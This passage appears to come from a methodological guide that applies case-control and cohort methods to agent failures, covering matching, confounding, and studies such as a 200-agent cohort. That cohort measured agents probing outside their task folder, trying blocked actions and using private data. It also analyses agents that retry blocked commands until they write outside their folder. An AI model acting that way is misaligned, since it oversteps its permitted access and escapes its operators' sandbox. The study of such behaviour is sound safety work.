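Confusing hard tasks with failing runs can also lead to bad decisions. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under fixed token budgets to see how many tasks different policies would solve. Stopping runs that looked likely to fail solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks, out of 250, than using another model's results to choose which tasks to attempt. Early stopping became useful only with simulated predictors that scored at least 0.84 within units, or 0.93 on a smaller budget. On SWE-rebench, adding a turn limit to the task-selection policy also reduced the number of tasks solved. This is evidence against cutting off long runs merely because failed runs tend to be longer.

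### When each agent tries each task once

Repeated attempts are expensive, and many benchmarks don't have them. A unit with only one attempt can't be mixed. Even with ten attempts per unit, few units are mixed when failures are rare. If every attempt had the 1.34% failure risk of the invented population, only about 13% of units with ten attempts would contain a failure.

An analyst can instead fit a model with a separate term for every task and every agent:

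outcome = task term + agent term + β × behaviour

The task terms account for difficulty and the agent terms account for strength, so β estimates the behaviour's remaining association with the outcome. This assumes that the effects of difficulty and strength are additive, so that an agent's advantage is the same on every task. The analyst can't fully check this assumption with one run per unit.

Gupta, Arora and Tankala (2026) used such a model in *TIMELINE-BENCH*, where 16 agents each attempted 56 video-editing tasks once. One behaviour they measured was checking a finished video and then rendering it again. The outcome was how often human editors judged the agent's video to be at least as good as a professional's.

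When controlling only for task, a one-standard-deviation increase in how much agents checked their work was associated with a 2.1-percentage-point increase in success rate. Controlling for agent as well reduced this to 1.5 points, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Some of the original association may exist because better agents check their work more. But about 70% of it remained, and this data set is too small to tell whether checking helps.

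Task difficulty mattered more than agent skill in this benchmark. Gupta and colleagues estimated that difficulty varied 2.6 times as much as skill. Every agent failed the same 35 of the 56 tasks, whereas only about 5 would have remained unsolved if each agent's successes had fallen on random tasks. The imbalance was similar in LiveClawBench, where predicting outcomes from a task's subject and difficulty rating gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.568 from the model alone.

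### Measuring difficulty

The invented population has perfect labels for easy and hard tasks, but real tasks don't. An investigator has several imperfect measures to choose from.

| Measure | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating | People who estimate how hard the task is | People and agents can find different things hard |
| Size of the correct fix | A known solution | A small fix can take a lot of understanding |
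| Other models' success rate | Runs by other models on the same task | Broken tests look like difficulty |
| Item response model | Runs by many models on many tasks | Broken tests again, and it assumes a single scale |
| Prediction from the task's description | Other tasks of known difficulty | Often inaccurate |

Human ratings of difficulty can work well. LiveClawBench sorted its tasks into three difficulty levels, and agents failed 31%, 71% and 96% of runs on them. Simple descriptions of a task are less reliable. Gupta and colleagues found that none of the requested video length, the number of source files or the editing skills needed predicted difficulty within a collection of similar tasks.

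Other models' results on a task are often a good measure of its difficulty. In the replay experiment, the two models' success rates on the same 500 tasks had a correlation of 0.86. But raw success rates can make the hardest tasks look easier than they are if only the strongest models have attempted them.

Item response models, which psychologists developed for exams, correct for this by estimating ability and difficulty together. The simplest is the Rasch model:

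probability of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the agent's ability and β is the task's difficulty. An agent succeeds half the time when the two are equal and 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) splits θ into one part for the language model and another for the software around it. This makes it possible to combine results from benchmarks that share few agents, because the same models and software often appear in different combinations.

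Ge and colleagues also predicted the difficulty of tasks that no agent had attempted, using the problem statement, the project's code, the tests and the correct solution. On the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, their predictions of whether an agent would succeed had an AUROC of 0.841, or 0.786 with features from the problem statement alone. These scores partly reflect model strength, since a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate scored 0.718.

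*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) tested such predictions on 17 benchmarks and found the same problem. Treating every task as equally difficult still gave an AUROC of 0.715. The paper therefore also compared the predicted difficulties with those from a Rasch model. The rank correlation was 0.40 when the predictor had trained on other tasks from the same benchmark and 0.23 when the benchmark was new.

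### Residual confounding

Adjusting for a poor measure of difficulty removes only part of the confounding, and epidemiologists call the rest residual confounding. Suppose the investigator mislabels the difficulty of some sessions in the invented population, at the same rate for easy and hard tasks and regardless of blocks or failures. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio then depends heavily on the error rate.

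| Sessions with the wrong label | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05 |
| 5% | 2.59 |
| 10% | 3.06 |
| 20% | 3.84 |
| 50% (labels assigned at random) | 4.84 |

Difficulty labels that are wrong for 20% of sessions have a correlation of about 0.5 with true difficulty, higher than the 0.40 that Krsteski and Meyer achieved. Yet adjusting for these labels removes only about a third of the excess. Investigators who adjust for difficulty should therefore also report how well they measured it.

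The usual measures of task difficulty, such as patch size and estimated completion time, can be far off. *Beyond Resolution Rates* reports twelve tasks that no agent solved, though each needed changes to at most eight lines in a single file. Human raters estimated that four of them would take less than 15 minutes and the other eight between 15 minutes and an hour.

The best agents found the right file in all twelve tasks and edited it in ten, but usually made the wrong kind of change. In one task, a plotting program doubled a figure's resolution every time it saved and reloaded the figure on certain screens. The correct fix was three lines in the code that saves figures, but the best agent spent 61 steps and edited four files in the code that displays figures.

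An investigator who stratified by fix size would put these twelve tasks in the same stratum as the 25 tasks with similarly small fixes that every agent solved. Suppose agents edited several files in 60% of runs on the unsolved tasks and in 30% of runs on the solved ones. The odds ratio within this "easy" stratum would be

(0.6 / 0.4) ÷ (0.3 / 0.7) = 3.5

even if editing fewer files would not have rescued a single run.

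Some apparent difficulty may also come from the grading. On the unsolved tasks, the correct fix had to make an average of 2.42 failing tests pass, compared with 1.24 on the solved ones. More tests give an agent more to get right, but also bring a greater chance that one of the tests is faulty. Krsteski and Meyer describe a task that their predictor rated as about average in difficulty but that agents solved only 9% of the time. OpenAI's audit had already found that the task's description left out necessary information. A Rasch model would give this task a high difficulty score without distinguishing a flawed description from real difficulty.

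How to handle broken tests depends on the question. An investigator studying which behaviours go with failing a test can treat broken tests as another source of difficulty and adjust for them. If she wants to know which behaviours lead to bad work, she should remove the tasks with broken tests before comparing transcripts.

### Difficulty estimated from the runs under study

A task's failure rate in the investigator's own data is a flawed measure of its difficulty because it is calculated from the outcomes she is trying to explain. With one run per task, the rate is 100% if the run failed and 0% if it succeeded, so stratifying by it would leave no stratum with both failures and successes.

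More runs per task reduce the problem only slowly. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues checked this on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark with about four runs per unit. The median pooled AUROC was 0.954 when they scored each run by its unit's failure rate, including that run, and 0.855 when they left that run out.

Leaving a run out when calculating its task's failure rate creates another problem, which Bulut works out in detail. Suppose a model fails five of its ten attempts at a task. For each failed run, four of the other nine failed, a rate of 44%. For each successful run, five of the other nine failed, a rate of 56%. The same task therefore looks easier for the failed runs than for the successful ones. An investigator who then compares runs with equal rates will be comparing failures on one task with successes on a slightly easier one.

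Grouping tasks by failure rate can also hide a real effect. Suppose 200 tasks would be equally hard if no commands were blocked. On half of them, the system always blocks a necessary command and the agent fails 40% of the time. On the other half, it never does and the agent fails 20% of the time. With enough runs per task, the grouping puts all the blocked runs in one stratum and all the others in another. Neither stratum contains both kinds of run, so comparisons within strata miss the doubled risk of failure.

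Investigators can more safely estimate difficulty from runs outside the analysis, such as other models' runs or a reserved half of each model's attempts. If the exposure is part of the task, those runs will also include it, so a human rating of the task's difficulty without the exposure would be better.

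## Matching runs, and matching too closely

When a model has attempted the same task several times, an investigator can pair each failed run with a successful run by the same model, in the same configuration, on the same task. Task difficulty and model strength are then the same for both runs, so the investigator does not need to measure difficulty to control for it. Matching on only the model or only the task is not enough, as the conflicting results on run length showed.

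### Analysing matched pairs

The invented population has no repeated tasks, but the investigator can still match on difficulty. For each of the 440 failures on easy tasks, she draws one control at random from the successful sessions on easy tasks, and she does the same for the 900 failures on hard tasks. On average, the 1,340 pairs look like this:

| | Control met a block | Control met no block |
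|---|---|---|
| Case met a block | 303.3 | 376.7 |
| Case met no block | 183.5 | 476.5 |

In about 780 pairs, both sessions met a block or neither did. These concordant pairs can't show whether blocks go with failure. In the other 560 pairs, called discordant, only one session met a block. If blocks made no difference, that session would be the failed one about half the time. As Vandenbroucke and colleagues explain, the matched odds ratio is simply the ratio of the two kinds of discordant pairs:

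376.7 / 183.5 = 2.05

This is the same as the Mantel–Haenszel estimate for the whole population.

Conditional logistic regression extends the method to several exposures and several controls per case. It gives each matched set *i* its own intercept αᵢ, so that run *j* has odds of failure exp(αᵢ + β*x*ᵢⱼ). It then asks how likely it is that the run that failed would be the one to fail, given that exactly one run in the set did. If run 0 is the case and runs 1 to *m* are the controls, this probability is

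*L*ᵢ = exp(β*x*ᵢ₀) / [exp(β*x*ᵢ₀) + exp(β*x*ᵢ₁) + … + exp(β*x*ᵢₘ)]

The intercept has cancelled, along with the effect of everything the runs in the set have in common. The software multiplies the *L*ᵢ of all the sets and finds the β that makes the product largest. In a concordant pair, *L*ᵢ is ½ whatever β is, so the pair does not affect the estimate. For discordant pairs, the best value of exp(β) is again 2.05. If a set contains two or more failures, the denominator has a term for every way of choosing that many runs from the set.

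An ordinary logistic model with a separate intercept for each pair gives the square of the right answer, here 4.2, because there is so little data per intercept. The error shrinks as sets get larger, but it is still a danger when an analysis adds an indicator for every model–task unit and each unit has only two or three runs.

### Why matching alone doesn't remove confounding

Matching controls to cases doesn't by itself take care of the confounder, although many people believe it does. In a case-control study, investigators match successes to failures, which doesn't make exposed and unexposed runs alike in the confounder. Matching does make the two groups alike in a cohort study, because investigators there match unexposed people to exposed ones, as Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020) explain in *Causal Diagrams*. *Unconditional or Conditional Logistic Regression Model for Age-Matched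 Case–Control Data?* describes matching as a common way to adjust for confounding at the design stage, which is a fair description of a cohort study but not of a case-control study.

Suppose the investigator forgets the pairs and puts all 2,680 sessions in one two-by-two table. About 487 of her controls met a block and 853 did not, so the odds ratio is

(680 / 660) ÷ (487 / 853) = 1.81

Without matching, the estimate would have been 4.84. Matching replaced a large overestimate with a smaller underestimate. Hard tasks make up 67% of the matched controls but 19% of all sessions that didn't fail. Because blocks are more common on hard tasks, they are overrepresented in the matched controls, at 36% instead of 18%.

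*Thrombosis after Travel* (Rothman, 2006) says that ignoring the matching biases the odds ratio towards 1 whenever the matching variable is related to the exposure. *Case–control matching* (Mansournia, Jewell and Greenland, 2017) gives an example in which confounding by age hides the harm from an exposure. The odds ratio is 0.86 without any adjustment, 1.68 after matching on age but ignoring the matching in the analysis, and 2.00 after matching and adjusting for age. The paper also shows that the bias disappears when the exposure has no effect. If difficulty is the only confounder, ignoring the matching can therefore make a real effect look smaller but cannot produce a false one.

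Epidemiologists disagree about what to call this. Mansournia and his co-authors consider it a selection bias on top of the original confounding, while Pearce (2016) writes in *Analysis of matched case-control studies* that matching can introduce confounding. In *Does matching introduce confounding or selection bias*, Wan, Sutcliffe and colleagues (2024) question whether the usual account holds for exactly matched designs. Under any of these names, the investigator gets 1.81 if she ignores the matching and 2.05 if she accounts for it.

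Matching can improve precision. With unmatched controls, she has few successful sessions on hard tasks to compare with her 900 failures on hard tasks. She would need about 2,800 unmatched controls to estimate the adjusted odds ratio as precisely as with 1,340 matched ones. Matching doesn't always help this much. In the age example, it only narrowed the 95% interval from 1.38–2.89 to 1.42–2.81, and Mansournia and colleagues give another example in which it made the estimate slightly worse.

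An analysis can sometimes respect the matching without keeping the pairs. All 440 easy pairs have the same value of the matching variable, so any easy control could have been paired with any easy case. Mansournia and colleagues recommend merging such sets. The investigator then has one easy stratum and one hard one, and gets the same estimate of 2.05 with a slightly smaller standard error. Merging also keeps a readable case in the analysis when its control has a damaged log.

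Loose matching needs further adjustment. If an analyst matches tasks within wide bands of estimated difficulty, the failures in each band will still tend to come from its harder end. She can add a term to the statistical model for each task's distance from the middle of its band.

### Three kinds of overmatching

Even if matching on difficulty helps, matching on everything else that two runs might share can waste data or make the answer wrong.

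Matching on something that is closely tied to the exposure but does not otherwise affect failure wastes pairs. Suppose different machines use different versions of the command filter, and some versions refuse many harmless commands. If the investigator also matches on version, usually either both sessions in a pair will have had a command refused or neither will. With a tenth as many discordant pairs (those in which only one session had a command refused), the odds ratio would still be about 2.05, but its 95% interval would widen from 1.7–2.4 to 1.2–3.6.

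Meisner, Mooney and Rabinowitz (2019), in *The curse of dimensionality*, found a likely example of overmatching in a study of severe diarrhoea among children in rural Kenya. The study compared 73 sick children with 73 others of the same age and sex from the same or a nearby village, and asked about contact with animals. Neighbours may well keep animals in similar ways, and for many of the exposures the two children in a pair seldom differed. Researchers can anticipate this problem by checking how well the matching variables predict the exposure. Ngo, Inouye and colleagues (2017), in *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies*, used partial R-squared, a measure of explained variation, to look for overmatching in 39 pairs of surgical patients, and found little.

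Matching on the task can also waste pairs if both runs in a pair usually have the same exposure. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports that two models attempting the same task at the command line use a similar mix of programs but share only 3% of their exact commands. Whether a run "used a database program" may therefore hardly vary within a task, while whether it "repeated the same command many times" can vary a lot.

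Matching on a step between the exposure and the failure **removes part of the effect**. Suppose that an agent that meets a block often starts retrying commands, and that the retrying is what leads it out of its folder. The 20,000 sessions on hard tasks might divide like this:

| | Sessions | Failed | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, many retries | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |
| Block, few retries | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
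| No block, many retries | 1,250 | 125 | 10% |
| No block, few retries | 8,750 | 175 | 2% |

Blocks double the risk from 3% to 6%, entirely by causing retries. But if the investigator matches on retries, she compares sessions that have the same risk with or without a block, so her odds ratio is 1 and she would conclude that blocks are harmless. If blocks also raised the risk in some other way, she would find only that part of the effect.

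Mansournia and colleagues give the example of a study of deaths before birth in which the control for each death is the next surviving baby born at the same hospital. If the exposure influences which hospital a woman chooses, and the hospital influences the baby's chance of survival, matching on hospital biases the estimated total effect. Investigators can undo the matching by weighting each record by the inverse of its chance of selection, but only if they know how many births each hospital had. A company that can count retries in all its sessions could undo matching on retries in the same way.

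Matching on a consequence of both the exposure and the failure creates an association between them. Users may interrupt a session because the agent has met a block, or because it has failed by writing in the wrong place. Suppose blocks are unrelated to failure, and users interrupt 5% of sessions with neither event, 30% with only a block, 60% with only a failure and 70% with both. If the investigator pairs each failure with a success that has the same interruption status, she gets a matched odds ratio of 0.31, as if blocks prevented failures. Interruption is a collider here, as storage was for the flagged transcripts. Ignoring the matching in the analysis doesn't remove the bias, because the odds ratio is still 0.32.

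### Features that don't vary within a task

If runs are matched on the task, an investigator can't study the effects of the task's own features. Every run of a task has the same instructions, permissions and tools, so every pair is concordant for them and the matched odds ratio is undefined. To test whether ambiguous instructions lead to unsafe acts, the investigator has to either compare different tasks and account for difficulty in some other way, or write two versions of each task, one with ambiguous instructions and one with clear ones.

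She can still test whether such a feature changes the effect of something else. If blocked commands have a matched odds ratio of 4 on tasks with ambiguous instructions and 1.5 on other tasks, the ambiguity probably affects how agents respond to a block.

A unit contributes to the analysis only if it is mixed, meaning that it contains both a failure and a success, and the exposure varies between its failed and successful runs. Tasks that a model always fails drop out, including any on which a bad instruction causes every attempt to fail. The results describe tasks that the model can do but doesn't do reliably, and the causes of failure may differ on other tasks.

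### Lee's study of tool choice

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) used mixed units, in which a model succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others, to study why models sometimes fail tasks they can do. The transcripts come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use applications such as calendars, online shops and spreadsheets. Twenty-two models attempted 108 tasks three times each. Of the 2,286 model–task units with all three runs, 1,485 failed every time, 286 succeeded every time and 515 were mixed.

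The exposure is how closely a run keeps to the tools that successful runs commonly use. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs. A run's adherence is the number of tools in both the list and the run, divided by the number in either. If the list has three tools and a run uses all three plus one other, its adherence is 3/4. This measure, called Jaccard similarity, ignores the order of the tools, how often the agent used them and the inputs it gave them.

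A successful run would score too well if Lee had used it to define the list. Lee therefore left out all runs by models from the same family, such as all the Claude models, when making the list for a given run. This required at least three successful runs by models from other families, which 488 of the 515 mixed units had.

Within these units, average adherence was 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that a difference of this size corresponds to an odds ratio for success of 1.24, or a success rate about 5 percentage points higher. Successful runs had the higher adherence in 59.8% of units.

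Several checks changed the gap without removing it:

| Change to the analysis | Gap in adherence |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.060 |
| List made from all successful runs, including the run itself | 0.082 |
| List leaves out only the same model's runs | 0.067 |
| Only tools whose names don't refer to the subject of the task | 0.036 |
| Adjusted for the length of the run | 0.053 |
| Without the most influential task | 0.050 |
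| Tools in more than 40%, 60% or 70% of successful runs | 0.055 to 0.062 |

The gap was significant by itself in 5 of the 11 model families, and close to zero (0.004) in DeepSeek's models.

Lee then measured the gap at several points in the run, using 454 units.

| Share of the run completed | Gap in adherence | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 | 0.74 |
| 25% | 0.011 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.012 | 0.09 |
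| 75% | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| 100% | 0.039 | below 0.0001 |

There was no significant gap in the first half, and the one at 75% would not be significant after correcting for five tests. Lee concludes that failing agents gradually drift away from the usual tools instead of making one fatal early choice. In support of this, a call to a tool outside the list made it 22.7 percentage points more likely that the next call would also be outside it.

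The final gap in this table is a third smaller than the main result of 0.060. Its sample differs mainly in leaving out runs with fewer than four tool calls, so part of the main result probably comes from agents that stopped almost immediately, before they could use most of the tools on the list.

### Does leaving the usual path cause failure?

Lee argues that because the model and the task are the same within a unit, only the randomness in how the model chooses its words can make one run succeed and another fail. That randomness can't depend on which run is going to succeed, so Lee treats the three runs as a natural experiment in which chance assigns some runs to high adherence and others to low adherence.

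The randomness makes the runs exchangeable, meaning there is no reason before they start to expect one to do better than another. But it affects everything the agent does, not just adherence. In a real experiment, a coin toss would decide only which tools an agent uses.

Suppose that in half of the runs in a unit, the agent happens to misread a date in a file. Those runs have an average adherence of 0.6 and fail 80% of the time, while the others have an average adherence of 0.7 and fail 20% of the time. Suppose also that adherence has no effect of its own. Average adherence is then

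- 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.62 in failed runs
- 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.68 in successful runs

The gap is 0.06, the same as Lee's. Forcing the agent back to the usual tools would not correct the date. Matching on task and model can't remove this kind of confounder, because it varies between runs of the same task by the same model.

The gap appears late, which also fits reverse causation. An agent that has already gone wrong may try unusual tools to recover. It would probably try several in a row, which would also explain why one such call tends to follow another. Many of the failed runs in *Failure as a Process* could no longer recover long before they ended, so a run may be beyond recovery before the agent's choice of tools looks unusual.

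Some of the gap may be part of the failure itself. In one task, the agent had to fetch data and create a milestone on GitHub, and the list contained tools for fetching data, writing a file and declaring the task finished. The successful run by the model GLM-4.6 took six steps. A failed run began with the same first five steps, then fetched a web page in a different format, made 32 more calls outside the list and ended without writing the file. Not writing the file was how this run failed, and it also lowered the run's adherence because the writing tool was on the list.

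Lee defends the causal reading with three pieces of evidence. When runs in a unit started with different tools, those that made the less common choice succeeded 51.3% of the time, so the first step didn't predict the outcome. No early gap appeared, though one should have if the random choices had favoured some runs from the start. The lists also came from other model families, so similarities between runs of the same model could not have inflated the gap.

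This evidence makes it less likely that the measurement is circular or that a bad first choice of tool dooms the run. But an agent can call the usual tool and misread the result, and a measure based only on tool names won't detect that. The interval at the halfway point also extends to 0.026, two thirds of the final gap, so a modest early difference remains possible. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved event within a run could cause both higher adherence and success. The association within units is convincing, but Lee has not yet established that adherence causes success. The estimate that restarting the least adherent third of runs would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7% depends on that causal claim.

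### Fixed effects for model–task units

When the outcome is a score instead of success or failure, analysts can make the same comparison with a linear model:

score = unit term + β × behaviour

The unit term, or fixed effect, absorbs everything that runs of one model on one task share. In effect, the regression subtracts each unit's averages and tests whether runs with more of the behaviour than their unit's average also have above-average scores for that unit. These terms don't bias β when units have few runs, unlike the separate intercepts in an ordinary logistic model.

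*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that try to make scientific programs run faster. Five agents attempted 32 tasks three times each, giving 480 runs in 160 units. The score is the percentage of running time saved, or zero if the program no longer works correctly. The researchers chose four features of the transcripts before fitting any model.

| Feature of the run | Units in which it varies | Change in score, percentage points (95% interval) |
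|---|---|---|
| Agent restored or selected an earlier version | 100 | −1.8 (−6.7 to 3.1) |
| 10 points more of its revisions did so | 145 | −0.4 (−3.0 to 2.3) |
| Agent linked changes in different layers, such as code and build settings | 69 | +5.6 (−3.4 to 14.7) |
| 10 points more of its linked changes did so | 150 | +0.2 (−2.8 to 3.1) |

All four intervals include zero, but the features could still matter. Linking changes in different layers, for example, could have an effect as large as 14 points. That feature varied in only 69 of the 160 units, so the other 91 added nothing to the estimate.

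Among the same runs, those that used profiling tools, which measure where a program spends its time, scored 17.9 points higher than those that measured nothing. Adjusting for task and model with separate additive terms reduced the difference to 8.1 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 19.0. Much of the raw difference came from which tasks and models the profiling runs involved.

The researchers did find differences within units for two of six kinds of optimisation. Runs scored 8.0 points higher if the final program changed or reused computations, and 8.9 points higher if it did more work in parallel. These features are much closer to the outcome, because an agent whose changes don't work may restore the original program, and the run then counts as having no optimisation. The features therefore partly record whether the agent found something that worked. Liu and colleagues call these comparisons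 exploratory, which is more cautious than Lee's description of a similar design.

### Choosing what to match on

The investigator should draw the causal diagram before picking controls. *A simulation study on matched case-control designs* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2016) compared matched and unmatched analyses with a third variable in nine different places in the diagram. When the variable was a confounder, matching worked as long as the analysis adjusted for it. When it was a step between exposure and outcome, or a consequence of both, only the analysis that neither matched nor adjusted was unbiased.

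For the effect of blocked commands on writes outside the folder, the choices might look like this:

| Variable | Place in the diagram | Match on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty, model | Causes both blocks and failures | Yes |
| Version of the command filter | Causes blocks, and failures only through them | No, it wastes pairs |
| Another folder with a similar name | Causes failures but not blocks | Not needed |
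| Number of retries | Comes from blocks and leads to failures | No, it removes part of the effect |
| Agent's report mentions the block | Comes from blocks only | No, it wastes pairs |
| User interrupted the session | Comes from both blocks and failures | No, it creates an association |

An investigator should match runs only on strong common causes of the exposure and the failure that were fixed before the exposure could occur. Mansournia and colleagues advise choosing just a few that she can measure well and adjusting for weaker confounders in the regression model. The causal diagram depends on the question. If she wants to know whether strict permissions lead to unsafe acts, permissions are the exposure, and she can't match on the task if every run of it has the same permissions.

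When she isn't sure where a variable belongs, she should record it and leave it out of the matching. Meisner and colleagues point out that an analyst can easily drop an unwise adjustment from a model but usually can't repair unwise matching after selecting the controls.

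## When an association supports a causal claim about unsafe behaviour

Suppose the investigator has confirmed her cases, drawn her controls properly, coded both groups from complete logs and adjusted for task difficulty. In the invented population, she gets an odds ratio of 2.05 for blocked commands. Whether this is enough evidence depends on the claim she wants to make.

| Claim | Example | What would support it |
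|---|---|---|
| The exposure predicts unsafe acts | Sessions with a block more often end in a write outside the folder | An association that holds in new sessions and uses only what was known before the act |
| A feature of the environment causes them | A stricter command filter leads to more such writes | Similar tasks under different filters |
| An earlier behaviour of the agent causes them | Retrying refused commands leads to such writes | Runs that were equally likely to fail until the agent began retrying |
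| A property of the model causes them | Training a model to persist after errors leads to such writes | Models that differ in that property and in little else |

Prediction is the least demanding use of an association. Sessions with a blocked command make up 18% of the invented population and contain 680 of the 1,340 failures, so a company that reviews only those sessions will find about half of its failures. The association is useful for this purpose even though hard tasks explain part of it, because sessions on hard tasks are worth reviewing too.

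Thousands of runs can establish that one model writes outside its folder twice as often as another, but they can't show which of the many differences between the two models is responsible. For that question, the study has only two observations, one per model.

The effects of the environment are easy to confuse with the effects of the agent's behaviour. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews evaluations of skills, which are reusable instructions or programs that an agent can choose to load. Offering a skill changes the environment, while loading it is something the agent does. Suppose the list of skill descriptions in the agent's instructions helps with every task, but the skills themselves are useless. Offering them then raises the success rate, even though loading one doesn't help.

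Many evaluations compare runs in which the agent loaded a skill with runs in which it didn't. Zhang points out that the agent selected these groups, so the difference between them isn't a causal effect. Pairing each run with a run of the same task in which the skill is unavailable doesn't solve the problem. In Zhang's example, all tasks are identical, the skill is useless and every run has a 50% chance of success, but the agent happens to load the skill in exactly the runs that will succeed. Runs with the skill then always succeed, while the independent runs paired with them succeed half the time, so the skill seems to add 50 percentage points. Lee's causal claim about tool choice is open to the same objection.

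### Conditions for a causal reading

A causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Let *A* be 1 if a run has the exposure and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) be whether that run would fail with and without the exposure. Nobody can observe both for the same run. *Identification of causal effects in case-control studies* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2022) sets out when case-control data can still reveal the average effect. Those conditions, plus accurate measurement, apply to agents as follows.

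- **Comparable groups.** Among runs with the same measured characteristics *L*, the exposure must be unrelated to *Y*(1) and *Y*(0). This is plausible for a filter that the company installed before the run. It is much less plausible for a behaviour, because whatever made the agent retry a command may also make it fail.
- **A well-defined intervention.** If a run has exposure *a*, its outcome must equal *Y*(*a*). This requires the exposure to mean one thing. "Blocked command" covers both a refusal to read a settings file and a refusal to delete a database, which may have quite different effects.
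- **Both exposure levels possible.** For every value of *L*, the probability of exposure must be above 0 and below 1. If one model never retries a refused command, its runs contain no evidence about what retrying would do.
- **Sound selection.** The choice of controls must not depend on the exposure, as it does when a company keeps transcripts because they contain a refused command.
- **Sound measurement.** The records must be equally accurate for failed and successful runs, or the investigator must know how inaccurate they are.

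Good logs and careful sampling can meet the last two conditions. The first two are the main difficulty in the most developed study of this kind.

### A cohort of 200 agents

Jiang and Colditz have probably come closest to a full epidemiological study of unsafe agent behaviour. They set up 200 agents on nine models from five developers and gave each agent the same 18 data-analysis tasks in the same order. Each agent had a command line, a code interpreter and a notebook that kept its notes between tasks. The agents completed all 3,600 tasks.

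The exposure was curiosity, meaning that an agent opened a file in the task folder that the task didn't need. The agents knew which files they needed and that the others weren't part of the task, but nobody told them to open or avoid the others. The outcome was probing, which meant looking outside the folder, searching the system, inspecting the machine, trying something the environment blocked, or using private information the agent had found. Listing the contents of a neighbouring folder counted the same as using somebody's private data, so many of the events may have been fairly harmless.

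Agents were curious in 834 tasks (23%) and probed in 641 (18%). Jiang and Colditz counted curiosity only if it came before the probing in the same task. They compared these agents with agents that had never been curious, and put agents that had been curious only in earlier tasks in a separate category, as a smoking study might do with former smokers. After they adjusted for the model, the task and the number of commands so far, the odds ratio for probing was 1.96, with a 95% interval from 1.08 to 3.55.

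The interval is wide for 3,600 tasks because the tasks weren't independent. All the probing came from 72 of the 200 agents, which probed in nearly nine of their 18 tasks on average. If the tasks had been independent, the interval would have been roughly 1.6 to 2.4. Jiang and Colditz correctly allowed for the clustering by agent.

The measurements look good. Fixed rules scored every command, and a language model separately rated every task. The two agreed on curiosity in 98.9% of tasks (kappa 0.97) and on probing in 98.4% (kappa 0.95). A human reviewer who didn't know the scores agreed with the rules on all 50 tasks in a random sample, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to 7%.

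Jiang and Colditz also estimated that preventing curiosity would prevent 25% of the probing (95% interval 5% to 38%), if curiosity causes probing. In the invented population, the risk of failure is twice as high with blocked commands, on both easy and hard tasks. If the blocks cause that difference, removing all of them would prevent 40 failures on easy tasks and 300 on hard ones. That is 340 of 1,340 failures, so the preventable fraction is also 25%. If blocks have no effect on failure, the preventable fraction is zero, however strong the association.

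A second study followed 106 agents on the same nine models through 20 tasks each. The exposure was checking, defined as looking at the data before deciding how to analyze it. The outcome was a wrong or missing answer, which occurred in 631 of 2,120 tasks (30%). Agents that had checked more often in earlier tasks were less likely to give a wrong or missing answer on the next one, with an odds ratio of 0.82 (0.67 to 0.98) for each standard deviation of checking frequency. If the association is causal, about 7% of the wrong or missing answers (0% to 14%) would be avoided if every agent checked as often as the top quarter did.

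In the second study, when two agents running on the same model worked on the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs.

### A plan to explore

The strongest alternative explanation is that something else makes an agent both curious and likely to probe. Suppose an agent decides at its second command to find out what is on the machine. It opens a spare file at command 4 and lists the folders outside its own at command 9. The agent would have looked outside its folder even if there had been no spare file to open, although it opened the file first, the model and task are the same as in the comparison runs, and the odds ratio is above 1.

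The notebook could have a similar effect over longer periods. If an agent noted after its third task that the system contained interesting files, it may explore more in every later task. Adjusting for the model doesn't remove this effect, because two agents running the same model can have very different notes. Jiang and Colditz say they can't rule out unmeasured confounding.

Curiosity may still cause some of the probing. A spare file could mention a folder elsewhere on the machine, and the agent might go and look. The logs could help test this. The causal explanation becomes more likely if agents mostly probe places named in the files they had just opened, while a general plan to explore is more likely if they mostly search the system at random.

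A case-control sample from this cohort could check for such a plan directly. Penning de Vries and Groenwold suggest thinking of every case-control study as nested in a cohort, and here the cohort is already on disk:

1. For each of the 641 tasks with probing, the investigator notes the command at which the agent first probed.
2. She lists the other agents on the same model that had reached that command in the same task without probing.
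3. She draws one of them at random as the control, whether or not it probes later.
4. In both transcripts, she reads only the earlier commands and messages, and records whether the agent had been curious and whether it had already written down a plan to explore.

This requires at most 1,282 transcripts instead of 3,600. The smaller sample isn't needed to measure curiosity, because the rules have already scored every command, but it helps with planning, which a script can't easily recognise. If adjusting for planning reduced the odds ratio for curiosity from about 2 to about 1, the causal claim would be doubtful. If the ratio stayed near 2, the claim would be stronger, though the adjustment would miss any plan that an agent followed without writing it down. The investigator should also resample whole agents to calculate the interval, because the cases still come from only 72 agents.

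### What would make an agent less curious?

The preventable fraction assumes that somebody prevents curiosity, but there are several ways to do that.

| Intervention | What else it might change |
|---|---|
| Remove the unneeded files | The agent may look for something interesting outside the folder |
| Block access to them | The agent now meets refusals, and trying something blocked can count as probing |
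| Tell the agent not to open them | The agent may become more careful about everything outside its task |
| Retrain the model | Many other behaviours |

Jiang and Colditz suggest limiting which files an agent can open. That might prevent probing, but it could also mean that trying to open a file out of curiosity counts as probing under their definition. An instruction might reduce probing by much more than 25%, because an agent that obeys it may also stay out of other folders. The single odds ratio of 1.96 doesn't predict the effect of any of these changes.

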